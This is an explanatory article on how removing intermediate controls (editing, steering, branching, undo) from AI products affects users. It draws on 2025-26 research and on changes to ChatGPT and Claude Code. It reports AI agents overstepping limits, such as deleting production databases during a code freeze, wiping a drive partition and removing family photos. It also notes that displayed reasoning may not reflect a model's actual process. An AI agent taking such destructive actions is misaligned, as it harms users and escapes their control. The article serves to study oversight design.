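# What users lose when AI products remove controls for editing, steering and partly overriding the AI

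## What are intermediate controls, and what remains without them?

Intermediate controls are any means of changing part of what an AI does or produces without accepting or stopping the whole. Examples include editing an earlier chat message, correcting one formula in a finished spreadsheet, and redirecting an AI agent halfway through a job. An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and acts on files, websites or other programs along the way. Without intermediate controls, the user is left with an accept-or-abort interface, where they can only take the result or action as offered, or refuse or stop it entirely. Some AI companies have removed intermediate controls from their products, which affects how people correct errors and whether they try to.

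### One task, two interfaces

A user with a sales workbook in Excel might want revenue weighted by the probability of each sale, totals for each priority level, and no duplicate entries, even ones that differ only in capitalization. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had people do tasks like this with two versions of the same agent.

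The full version, PISTA, first lists the actions it will take and the decisions still open, such as how to treat missing values. The user can reorder, add or delete items. PISTA then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, a side panel shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. A user who notices that the formula reads the wrong column can make a localized edit, a correction limited to one step or one part of an output. If later steps depend on the edited formula, PISTA recomputes them on a new branch. Branching means returning to an earlier point in a conversation or task and continuing differently while keeping the old version, so the user can switch between the two outcomes to compare them.

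The other version of the agent has none of these controls. It applies its changes directly to the spreadsheet and writes a summary of what it did. A user who dislikes one column can keep it, discard all the work, or re-prompt, which means asking the AI again in a new message and may lead it to redo everything. Many participants were reluctant to re-prompt for that reason, and worried that the agent would break the spreadsheet. Re-prompting is often the only way to make a correction in an accept-or-abort interface, and it is a weak substitute for these controls. The user can name the part that is wrong, but the interface provides no way to keep the other parts unchanged. One participant using this version wrote out the whole price calculation again, including which sheet held the prices. With a localized edit, the same person only had to ask for the formula to be applied to orders 1 to 7.

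### Before, during and after

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. It treats three of its twelve failure types as one missing capacity at three moments: limiting what the agent will do, stopping it while it acts, and reversing the action afterwards. Intermediate controls can be divided the same way.

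Before the work starts, a user can edit the plan and set limits, such as which folders the agent may open, how much it may spend, or which actions need approval. How well these limits hold depends on how the product enforces them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a company's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. Giving the agent an account without permission to delete anything limits it much more firmly.

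While the agent works, the user may be able to pause it, steer it or take over. Steering means giving the agent new direction without ending the task. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which examined 22 agent systems, distinguishes interruption, where the user pauses or stops the activity, from takeover, where the user assumes direct control of the task environment or of some steps. A partial override, a related control found in vehicles and aircraft, lets the user take over or switch off one function of an automated system while the others keep working. For example, a driver can steer by hand and leave the speed to cruise control. Designers of even a plain pause button have to decide whether the agent aborts at once or finishes the current step, since aborting in the middle of moving a folder may leave half the files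 in each place.

After the AI has acted, users can still control the result through localized edits, branching and undo. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a usability study, recommends *selective revert*, which undoes some changes and keeps the rest. Participants in the study often felt trapped in a poor course of action once they had sent the first prompt. Undo works only if the action leaves behind what is needed to reverse it. While clearing one project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Designers therefore determine much of what users can undo by choosing in advance which operations the agent may run.

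### Why visibility and permission prompts are something else

Seeing what an agent does is different from being able to change it. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) reviewed eleven agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing, and put the explainability of the agent's activities and user control in separate categories. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also code the two separately, with limited visibility in 38 of their incidents and insufficient control in 81. These are counts of publicised cases, so they don't show how often either problem occurs. Interface researchers have older terms for the distinction. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of understanding what a system has done, and the gulf of execution is the difficulty of turning an intention into an action.

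A control is of little use unless the user can see when to use it and on what. One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A pause button would probably not have saved the folder, because the user had no sign that it was time to press it. Seeing the current step may not be enough either. In an early trial of the spreadsheet agent, all eight participants found step-level edits useful, but five hesitated to make them because they could not predict what would change in later steps. Sabouri and colleagues added branching in response.

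Conversely, a user may be able to read a complete log of an agent's actions but have no way to alter them, or may notice a problem too late to stop it. A coding agent running in Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Feng, Kim and colleagues also point out that the "thoughts" an interface displays may not match the process that produced the agent's actions.

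A permission prompt lets the user allow or refuse one action before an agent takes it. Liang and colleagues classify this as user control, which is reasonable because a refusal affects what happens next. But a prompt with two buttons is still an accept-or-abort interface, applied to a single action. The user of the sales workbook can allow or forbid "remove duplicate rows" but cannot answer "yes, but keep the most recent entry". If the product adds a text field for that answer, and the agent acts on it, the user can steer through the prompt. The software also determines when a prompt appears, whereas a person can press pause at any time. Long runs of routine prompts also lead to approval fatigue, a decline in the user's attention to them.

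### Steerability as a quantity

A separate team, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, define steerability formally. An agent's work is a sequence of actions, τ = (s₁, …, s_N). The agent divides the sequence into segments, and each segment m has a control point c_m, such as a choice between two methods or a request for confirmation. At that point the user applies an intervention u_m, and the agent continues along a modified path τ′. Let τ* stand for the path that the user meant to bring about. Steerability is then the expected similarity of the two:

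S(H, C) = E[ sim(τ′, τ*) ]

H is the user, C is the agent, and the expectation is taken over control points and interventions. In the workbook, the intervention might be "ignore capital letters when comparing names", and τ* would be the old path with only that comparison changed. An agent scores badly if it disregards the instruction, and it also loses marks if it follows the instruction but rewrites the revenue formulas too. The measure therefore captures the side effects that made people afraid to re-prompt.

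This measure is not very good at detecting the removal of controls, however, because its expectation covers only the control points that the agent exposes. If a company deleted all of them except one at the end, where the user may accept or stop, an agent that reliably stopped on command would score perfectly, although the user could no longer steer it. A second measure in the same paper, structural steerability, would reflect the change because it compares the agent's control points with a reference set derived from an expert's demonstration. Wang, Yang and colleagues propose it as a diagnostic supplement, but it looks like the more informative measure for products that have lost controls. Both remain hard to compute because researchers lack large open datasets on how people intervene. The paper's practical concern is an agent that leaves users in a "binary accept-or-reject role" after carrying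 out a full plan.

### Five roles for the user

Where a given product stands can also be described by the part it leaves to its user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles:

| Role of the user | What the agent does | What the user can change | Example as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when the user calls on it | Everything; the user plans and drives the work | Microsoft Copilot |
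| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Plan and output, by direct editing; can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and consults the user | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over or edit freely | Gemini Deep Research |
| Approver | Works alone except at obstacles and consequential actions | Can allow or refuse, and may set in advance which actions need approval | Devin |
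| Observer | Everything | Nothing, apart from an emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

In one example, a user requests a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States at each of the five levels. As a collaborator, she deletes steps from the agent's plan and does the data analysis herself. As a consultant, she has to ask the agent for a new plan. Near the end, the agent may ask a consultant what the report most needs to contain, but it asks an approver only to say yes or no to a bullet-point format it has already chosen.

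Accept-or-abort interfaces fit the observer role and, more loosely, the approver role. An approver can set rules about approval in advance, which is an intermediate control of the "before" kind, and the agent may offer alternatives after a refusal. Without those two features, an approver can do little more than an observer with an off switch, although the approver can do it more often.

The model, the tools and the computer stay the same throughout the example. Feng, McDonald and Zhang use this to argue that autonomy is a design decision separable from capability, so a company can upgrade its model without moving its users from collaborator to approver. They still see uses for higher levels of autonomy, because an approver makes far fewer low-stakes decisions and because users who intervene in material too complex for them to follow may make the result worse.

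Such schemes derive from the ten-step scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which runs from full human control to a computer that acts alone. Halfway up the scale, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, which is close to the approver's position today. Later research paid particular attention to the middle levels. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes them as a way to keep operators involved and so reduce the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty people have in noticing faults and taking over after automation has been doing the work.

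### Four kinds of removal

When users complain that a company has removed a control, they may mean one of four things. The company may have deleted the function. It may have hidden the control, which still works for anyone who finds it. It may have changed the default; for example, an agent that used to wait for approval may now approve its own actions unless the user turns this off. Or the control may still be on the screen but no longer have any effect.

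Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, supplies terms for most of this. An affordance is a property of a thing that makes some action possible for a particular person; a vertical door handle, for example, affords pulling. Gaver separates the affordance from the information about it. A working control that nobody can perceive is a hidden affordance, and a visible sign of an action that is not possible is a false affordance. Where both the affordance and the sign are missing, people will usually not think of the action. When a control is deleted, users may therefore lose more than its function, since someone who has never seen an edit button may not think of correcting a single step. A changed default falls outside Gaver's scheme because it leaves the control and its sign in place but alters the outcome for people who do nothing.

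Feng, Kim and colleagues expect developers to drop useful controls out of convenience, under market pressure, or after A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. They also expect developers to hide controls, and suggest that regulators set rules on how many clicks a user needs to reach the page for editing an agent's memory.

Controls that have no effect are the hardest to recognise. They can give users perceived control, the feeling of influencing the outcome, without effective control, the ability to change it. In *The Illusion of Control*, an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 762 people in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, using a "popularity" slider that,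 in one condition, just shuffled the posts. They found a much smaller effect, and only among participants who used the slider. A control that doesn't work may therefore earn a company less goodwill than the first study suggested, but satisfaction ratings are still a poor way to find out whether a control works.

Controls in real products often work only partly. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* used data from 22,722 volunteers to audit YouTube's controls over recommendations. According to Engadget, a technology news site, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, "remove from watch history" 29 percent, "dislike" 12 percent and "not interested" 11 percent. An agent's text box can be a false affordance in the same way, if it accepts the instruction "change nothing" and the agent then changes things. Repeated experiences like this may lead to learned helplessness,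 psychologists' term for making less effort to change a situation after one's actions have made no difference.

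## Which AI products have removed such controls, and why?

The best-documented removals of 2026 were in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs in a terminal (a text-only window). OpenAI deleted one function outright and restored another within months. Most of the changes to Claude Code hid information or changed a default.

| What users lost | When | What they still had | Company's reason | Latest known state |
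|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: arrows for switching between versions of a message | February 2026, on some accounts | Editing, retrying, branching into a new chat | Conflicting answers | Unsettled; the arrows came back, then failed again in August |
| ChatGPT: editing any message except the last | Spring 2026 | Editing the last message, branching into a new chat | Faster loading, according to users | Back by June 2026 |
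| ChatGPT: canvas, a side panel for editing text and code | May 28, 2026 | Prompts, and blocks for text and code inside the chat | The blocks take over its functions | Gone from newer models; direct editing exists in other OpenAI products |
| Claude Code: names of the files the agent reads | Early 2026 | Interrupting and steering; names in a more detailed view | Too much output on long tasks | Names appear only in the detailed view |
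| Claude Code: the model's thinking text | February 2026 | Interrupting and steering; a setting that shows summaries | Less delay; few people read it | Hidden unless the user changes the setting |
| Claude Code: high reasoning effort as the default | March 4, 2026 | A command for choosing the effort | Long delays | Anthropic restored it on April 7 |

Most of the evidence about how users reacted comes from forum posts, which show what people objected to and what they did instead, but not how many people the changes affected.

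### Message versions in ChatGPT

When a ChatGPT user edits an earlier message, the conversation starts a new branch from that point, and the replies to the old wording stay on the old branch. A reply in *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, explains that users can return to those replies with a small toggle beside the message, such as "2/2". The same toggle lets users compare a regenerated response with the one it replaced. Without it, users can still edit a message, but they can't go back to the old branch afterward.

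Around February 19, 2026, the arrows for switching between message versions disappeared from some ChatGPT accounts. Posters in the thread *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows* could still find the old text through ChatGPT's search but could not open it. The problem depended on the account, not the browser or device, and several posters lost the arrows on a paid account but kept them on a free one. One subscriber tried to ask a follow-up question about an earlier reply and lost access to a response that had taken 38 minutes to generate. By mid-March, the thread had 83 comments from 45 participants.

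OpenAI's answers were inconsistent. An early reply in the thread reported that the arrows still appeared in testing. A user in *Support Can't Restore 1/2 Version Arrows* quotes support as calling their absence "expected behavior at this time", with no date for a fix. Support reportedly told someone else that the arrows had only ever been an experiment, though another poster warned that the automated support assistant often makes things up. Support was also asking users for network logs and screen recordings, which suggests it was looking for a fault. In *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT*, replies signed "Mark G." blamed first the mobile app and then a difference between Chrome and Edge. After a user sent a screenshot of the problem in Chrome, the third reply suggested that OpenAI had never officially released the feature.

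A commenter in *Why did ChatGPT make editing worse?*, a June thread, offers a more plausible explanation. ChatGPT's code contains switches that turn on variants of editing and branching for subgroups of users, apparently as a test. This would explain why one person's two accounts behaved differently. Feng, Kim and colleagues expected this kind of A/B test to deprive users of useful controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that the test is the cause.

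### The limit on editing earlier messages

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT so that users could edit only their latest message and retry only the latest response. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Quietly Restricts Message Editing to Most Recent Prompt Only* reports that OpenAI documented the limit on its help page for the GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models but did not announce it.

The objections in *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT* come mostly from people who regularly worked by editing messages. Fiction writers went back to change a detail early in a story and continued from there. Others edited messages to ask a side question or to control what was in the model's context. They could still branch into a new chat, but one user who builds imaginary worlds had made so many branches that they filled the chat list.

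Posters in the forum thread said, second-hand, that OpenAI made the change so conversations would load faster. One replied that nobody cares about loading speed if they can't have the conversation they want. Another would have accepted longer waits and asked for a switch to turn the old behaviour back on. AI Productivity guessed that the newer models had a technical constraint. But a poster in *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses* reported that people who had not updated their mobile app could still edit freely, so the limit was probably in the interface.

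Editing came back. By June, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* said that users could edit any of their messages, retry any response, or select "Branch in a new chat" to continue from an earlier point. That help page was out of date in at least one respect, because it still listed canvas as available with a model that had lost it, but forum posts from June and August also describe editing as working. A later version of the page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, no longer covers editing, so it does not show whether users could still edit messages in late November.

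The evidence about the version arrows is less clear. The last post in *Support Can't Restore 1/2 Version Arrows* announces their return, and a user in *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT* saw them return and then vanish. On August 21, posters in *Urgent regression* (2026) described a new pattern in which the arrows appeared after an edit but disappeared when the page reloaded. The same day, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that long conversations on the web would load in smaller sections instead of all at once.

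That timing is only circumstantial evidence, and some posters had noticed the trouble a day earlier. But the workarounds suggest a loading fault, since they show that the old branches still existed. Users got the arrows back by adding "?message" to the end of a chat's web address, and one recovered the missing versions from the JSON file in a data export, although the HTML file in the same export left them out. A poster in *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows* also recalls an earlier episode in 2025, when ChatGPT's edit button disappeared and took three to four weeks to return for everyone.

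A fault can affect users much as a deliberate removal does. In *Urgent regression*, one person found that the button for regenerating a response could still be clicked but did nothing, an example of what Gaver calls a false affordance. In *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, a user could see a "6/6" counter in some chats but could not move between the versions. The edit button still worked, but without a way back to earlier versions, the user had grown more cautious about editing. Before editing one message, they copied part of it into an Outlook draft in case the original became unrecoverable.

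### Canvas and its replacements

Of these cases, Canvas is the clearest example of a control being removed. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* describes it as a side panel that sometimes opened when a user was editing text or previewing code. It suited local edits, such as changing one sentence or one line of code.

OpenAI removed canvas from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking on May 28, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Its stated reason was that "writing blocks" and "code blocks" inside ordinary responses now supported the same kinds of work. Paying users could keep canvas by choosing an older model, but only until OpenAI retired those models.

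How much users lost depends on what the blocks allow, but the notes describe them only as supporting "writing and coding functionality". If users can type into a block, mostly the layout has changed. If they have to ask ChatGPT for each correction, they can no longer edit one passage directly, and each request may also alter the surrounding text.

Direct editing returned a few months later in separate products. In Pages, which OpenAI launched on September 29, users can write and edit a document themselves or ask ChatGPT to revise it. In ChatGPT Slides, released on October 16, they can change text, images, shapes and charts by hand. Both are part of Space, a shared work area that OpenAI offered to eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, but not to people on the free plan or the cheaper Plus plan. Free and Plus users did get a ChatGPT sidebar for Microsoft Word in September, which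 can revise selected text in a document they can also edit themselves.

### File names in Claude Code

Claude Code shows a running list of its steps in the terminal as it reads files, searches folders, edits code and runs commands. Until early 2026, the list named each file Claude Code read. Version 2.1.20 replaced the names with a count, such as "Read 3 files".

Developers objected that they had used the file names to decide when to interrupt the agent. One chief technology officer wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that in a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" may belong to a different part of the business. The agent chooses which files to read at the start of a task, so a developer can check in the first three seconds whether it is looking in the right place, then turn to other work. Another developer had often interrupted after seeing the file names to supply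 missing context, which saved thousands of tokens, the units of text that count against a user's allowance. A count of the files read did not help developers do this. One commenter asked what anyone could do with knowing that the agent had read two files, and another suggested that Claude might as well show only a spinner.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that when the product launched, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. Now it often ran for minutes, hours or even days, he said, and users complained that the output overwhelmed them. Terminals also have little space, and some display text slowly, so Anthropic chose to show a summary first and the details on request, an approach designers call progressive disclosure. Staff had used the new display for over a month before its release. Cherny reported that most users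 preferred it, but conceded that it had "missed the mark for a subset".

Anthropic responded by changing "verbose mode", an existing setting that had shown everything. The setting now added the file names to the normal view, and Anthropic moved thinking text and the output of subagents (helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task) behind a keyboard shortcut. Many developers had dismissed verbose mode because they remembered how much text it used to show. Some kept asking for only the file names, and Cherny maintained that the setting now provided this. When one of them suggested renaming the setting because its function had changed, Cherny agreed that Anthropic probably should have done so.

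Cherny explained that the shortcut for further detail showed only the last four messages because slow terminals flicker when a program draws a lot of text at once. Commenters objected that terminals have handled long text for decades, and that a standard program such as `less` could page through the full log. Cherny said that Anthropic had since rewritten its display code and would show more messages.

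This change did not remove any means of intervening. Developers could still press Escape, type a correction and let the agent continue, but they lost the sign that an intervention was needed at the moment when it would have taken the least work. Both steerability measures from Wang, Yang and colleagues would probably miss this loss, because neither covers what the user can see.

### Hidden thinking text

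The same developers were losing a second source of early warning. Reasoning models write intermediate text, usually called thinking, before they answer or act, and in February 2026 Claude Code stopped displaying it by default. Cherny said in another Hacker News discussion that most people don't look at this text, and that hiding it reduces delay because the system doesn't have to summarize it. The change affected only the display, and users can restore the summaries by adding a line to the settings file.

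Developers described several uses for the text of Claude's thinking. Some stopped Claude when its thinking went in the wrong direction. One had often seen the model write that it needed to look up several things and then fail to do so, and considered this a good time to step in. Another used a program to scan the thinking of unsupervised agents for words that suggested a problem. If the word "pragmatic" appeared, for example, the program interrupted the agent and instructed it to make the correct fix instead.

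Others doubted that the text was reliable enough for this. One developer had seen Claude write confused thinking and then do the right thing anyway. Interrupting an agent because of its thinking may therefore stop it when it was about to act correctly. A commenter also quoted Anthropic's research, which found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints it had been given, it acknowledged them in its thinking only 25 percent of the time. But some uses don't depend on how faithfully the text reflects the model's reasoning. One person read it to notice instructions missing from their prompt, and another mostly read it after a failure, to write a better request next time.

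Several commenters suspected that Anthropic instead wanted to keep competitors from training their models on Claude's thinking, a motive Cherny's explanation did not mention. Futurism's *Black Box AI* reports that developers at Claude Code workshops in London had noticed the missing text and were worried about how much autonomy agents were getting. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, responded to the wider worry by calling the system "incredibly secure" and saying the problem was communication, not a lack of controls.

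### Changed defaults

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Reasoning effort sets how long the model thinks. Longer thinking generally gives better results but takes more time and uses more of the user's allowance. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, high effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort performed slightly worse but responded much faster on most tasks.

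Users could raise the effort with a single command, and Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box. Even so, one developer on Hacker News learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and spent perhaps a day repairing the results. As users complained, Anthropic added a notice at startup and a selector beside the input, but most users stayed on medium effort. On April 7 the company reversed the change for everyone, calling the lower default the wrong tradeoff.

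This setting doesn't explain all the complaints. On March 26 Anthropic introduced a bug that made Claude discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and on April 16 it added an instruction to keep responses short, which harmed code quality. Users saw all three changes as a general decline. They had a control for only one of them and couldn't easily tell which one was affecting them.

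That winter, OpenAI also changed a control that let paying ChatGPT users choose how long the GPT-5.2 Thinking model reasoned. On January 10 it shortened the two quicker settings because users seemed to prefer faster responses, and by mistake it also shortened Extended, the setting for people who wanted more thought. It restored Extended on February 4. This was a mild case of a control losing some of its effect, since the option stayed in the menu but gave people less reasoning time than before for more than three weeks.

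Permission defaults have also changed. On September 14, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT use newly connected health data when relevant without asking each time, unless users have chosen otherwise. ChatGPT still asks before sensitive actions, such as emailing someone a training plan. Claude Code has gone further with an optional auto mode that, according to Anthropic (2026), replaces permission prompts with background safety checks.

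### Controls that OpenAI added

During the same months, OpenAI gave users more ways to steer its models. In February it described GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, as one that users can direct while it works. In March it introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, which shows a plan at the start of a response so that users can change its course before the answer is complete. This matters most on long tasks, where users might otherwise wait for the whole answer before discovering that the model had misunderstood them.

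In September, OpenAI (2026) extended steering to deep research, a function that searches many sources and writes a report. Users of ChatGPT Work, the company's agent for longer tasks, can now redirect the research as it runs. 9to5Mac reported that an August update gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for how much thought ChatGPT puts into a response. In September, OpenAI also removed the automatic switch to longer thinking on those plans and the web setting called "Higher intelligence", which arguably increased users' control because the choice is now theirs.

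Some added controls limit an agent before it starts. "Dots", agents that keep working between conversations, let users define what the agents may do on their own. The plugin for Apple Messages asks the user to approve the text and recipients before it sends anything, unless the user changes that default. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced monitoring that may pause a conversation if the agent seems to have misread its instructions, and the user then decides how to proceed. Because the software triggers the pause, this helps only if it detects the misunderstanding.

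Over the year, OpenAI mostly added controls that work before and during a task. Its removals mostly affected what users could do afterwards, such as returning to an old version or correcting a finished text by hand. Steering is a poor substitute for these later controls because it helps users who notice a problem while the model is still working, and many errors become visible only when the user reads the result.

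### Did any of these products leave only accept or abort?

After each of these changes, users could still do more than accept the AI's work or abort it. While OpenAI limited editing to the last message, a user who wanted to change an earlier instruction could send a correction at the end of the chat, or branch into a new chat from the response before the mistake and type a better instruction there. Branching achieves nearly the same result as editing, but it takes more steps and adds a chat to the user's list. Claude Code users could still interrupt and redirect the agent in all the same ways, and could switch the missing information back on.

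The missing arrows came closest, though only when a user was deciding whether to replace a fairly satisfactory response. Normally, the user could ask for another and return to the first if the second was worse. Without the arrows, asking for another risked losing the first. Users could avoid this by copying the text elsewhere beforehand, but that did not help with versions created months earlier, when they had every reason to expect the arrows to stay.

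In most of these cases, the change made it harder to intervene but still possible. The products moved the control into a settings file, added several steps to using it, or gave less information about when to use it. An experienced user can often work around such a change.

### Speed and the preferences of the majority

The companies' most common reason was to reduce delay. Anthropic cited it for hiding the thinking text and lowering the reasoning effort, OpenAI cited it for shortening thinking times, and users understood it to be the reason for the limit on editing. People who never go back to an earlier message get a faster product and lose nothing. But the companies published few figures on how much time the changes saved, so it is hard to compare this benefit with what other users lost.

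The other main argument is that most people don't use the control or prefer to do without it. OpenAI supported its new default for health data by saying that more than 70 percent of users already let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. If the earlier default was to ask, these users had chosen to change it, which is fairly good evidence of what they wanted. Cherny gave no figures to show that users prefer shorter output or that few read the thinking text. Before the file names disappeared, Anthropic tested the change for a month on its own staff, who may not work as its customers do. In its April review, the company acknowledged that neither internal use nor its standard tests had at first reproduced the quality problems customers were reporting, and it promised to have more employees use the public version.

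How often people use a control is also a weak measure of its value. The chief technology officer who checked file names needed them for a few seconds per task, and on most tasks they presumably confirmed that nothing was wrong. Counting how often the officer interrupted the agent would make the names look almost useless, even though they allowed the officer to leave the agent alone the rest of the time.

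Keeping every control as an optional setting makes each one easier to miss. One commenter counted four ways to configure Claude Code: a settings file, environment variables, typed commands and special keywords in the chat. Cherny also wanted to avoid "overly-specific settings", but his reason was that reusing verbose mode would keep the solution compatible with future versions. If options are easy to miss, the number of people who keep a default is poor evidence of whether they like it. Most Claude Code users stayed on medium effort even after Anthropic had made the setting more prominent, but the company concluded from customers' complaints that medium was the wrong default.

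## Why is an error harder to fix when the only choices are accept or start over?

A user who can only accept an AI's work or start over has to throw away the good steps to get rid of a bad one. The new run may then go wrong where the old one was right. If the user instead asks for a correction in the same conversation, the mistake stays in the text the AI uses for every later answer. The first two effects follow largely from probability. The third depends on how language models behave, and researchers have measured it in several experiments since 2025.

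### Throwing away good work

*OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) describes a tool that animates sketches. Its AI decides which pen strokes belong to which object, then plans how each object moves. It may plan the right flight path for a bird but assign one of the bird's strokes to a branch. If users could only accept or discard the proposal, they would have to discard a good flight path to fix one stroke, so the tool also lets them reassign the stroke by hand. In a test with eight people, participants repaired small faults themselves and asked for a new proposal when the old one wasn't what they intended.

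A simple calculation shows how much work starting over can waste. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability q, and the user needs all of them right. Work here means the number of steps the agent performs, including repeats.

| Way of correcting | Average cost in steps | n = 10, q = 0.95 | n = 20, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart until everything is right | n/qⁿ | 16.7 | 164.5 |
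| Return to the first wrong step | n(n+1)/(2q) − n(n−1)/2 | 12.9 | 43.3 |
| Check and repair each step as it happens | n/q | 10.5 | 22.2 |

If each of n steps independently goes right with probability q, a restart succeeds with probability qⁿ, because every step must go right in the same run. The user therefore needs 1/qⁿ runs on average, each with n steps. About 60 percent of runs succeed with ten steps and q = 0.95, but only about 12 percent succeed with twenty steps and q = 0.9.

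If users check each step as it happens, they have to redo only the step that failed. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability q, a task with n steps takes n/q step attempts on average.

Returning to the first wrong step falls in between. The agent first performs all n steps. If step k is the first wrong one, the user goes back to it and the agent repeats everything from there to the end, which is n − k + 1 steps. Once the earlier steps are right, step k needs 1/q attempts on average, including the one already made, which leaves 1/q − 1 repeats. Over all values of k, the lengths of these repeated stretches add up to n(n+1)/2. The total is n + (1/q − 1) × n(n+1)/2, which rearranges to the formula in the table.

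If an AI gets each of a task's n steps right with probability q, restarting after an error takes 1/qⁿ⁻¹ times as much work as repairing each step. For twenty steps, that ratio is 7.4 at q = 0.9 but only 1.2 at q = 0.99, so the missing control matters less with better models. Longer tasks raise the ratio again, to 7.4 for 200 steps at q = 0.99. If people give an agent tasks ten times as long once it makes a tenth of the errors, the ratio barely changes.

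Two more general analyses find the same pattern. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, show that the work required grows exponentially with the length of the task if every error means a complete restart, but can grow in proportion to the length if checked steps are kept. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) has models vote on the answer to each small piece of a task. The work required grows exponentially with the number of steps in a piece. With one step per piece, it grows only slightly faster than the length of the task, because longer tasks need more votes per step.

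### What happens when the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that users notice every error, that attempts are independent, and that checking is free.

If a user catches only nine out of ten wrong steps, the twenty-step task takes 22.0 steps with step-by-step repair and 132 with restarting, both fewer than before because some errors get through. With either method, the finished work is completely right only 80 percent of the time. Step-by-step repair therefore saves work but doesn't improve the result, unless errors are easier to spot at the step where they happen, as Sabouri and colleagues found with their spreadsheet agent. Liu and colleagues also show that extra retries don't make the accepted steps more reliable. By their worst-case formula, a 95 percent chance of getting all twenty steps right requires that no more than about one accepted step in 390 is wrong.

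Attempts may also fail in the same way each time. If a request for "revenue" doesn't mention tax, an agent may leave tax out on every run. Restarting or regenerating that step then won't help, and the user has to change the instruction or type in the right formula. An average success rate can hide such cases. When Liu and colleagues gave models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem in a set, models with similar accuracy on the first attempt differed widely in how many problems they solved at least once.

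Restarting takes fewer steps on average when errors cluster in the same runs. In the extreme case, nine runs in ten are entirely right and the tenth is entirely wrong. Restarting a twenty-step task then takes an average of 20/0.9, or 22.2 steps, the same as the step-by-step figure in the table.

Time spent checking can make restarting faster than pausing to check each step. Suppose a restart needs only one check at the end, such as running a test, and that this takes as long as checking one step. For the ten-step task, restarting is faster once a check takes longer than about 0.7 of a step. For the twenty-step task, a check would have to take as long as about ten steps. A person may well need that long to check something an agent did in two seconds, so frequent pauses can waste more of the user's time than they save. But if nobody can judge the result without reading every step, the user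 has to read every step again after each restart.

### Breaking parts that were right

Starting over repeats steps that had already gone well, and each may now go wrong. Suppose a ten-step task has one error, and each step independently has a 95 percent chance of success. A complete rerun then has a 37 percent chance of getting at least one of the nine good steps wrong. With twenty steps, one error and a 90 percent chance of success per step, the risk to the nineteen good steps rises to 86 percent.

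Re-prompting for a single change carries the same risk if the model rewrites the whole document to make it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how well 19 models preserve content while editing. Each model was given a real document from one of 52 fields, such as an accounting ledger, and asked to make a change that another instruction could reverse. For example, a model split the ledger into a file for each type of expense, then merged the files back in date order. With no mistakes, the result would match the original ledger. Each instruction went to the model in a new session, so mistakes could carry over only through the document.

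After two edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) scored between 94 and 97 percent. The damage built up gradually, and after twenty edits they had lost about a quarter of the content on average. The errors were severe but sparse, which makes them easy to miss when skimming a long document. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

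These edits, such as splitting up a whole ledger and reassembling it, were harder than most corrections, so the test probably overstates the damage from a small request like changing one figure. Four models did slightly worse when they had basic tools for reading files, writing them and running code, partly because they still tended to write out whole files instead of changing one passage.

### Mistakes that stay in the conversation

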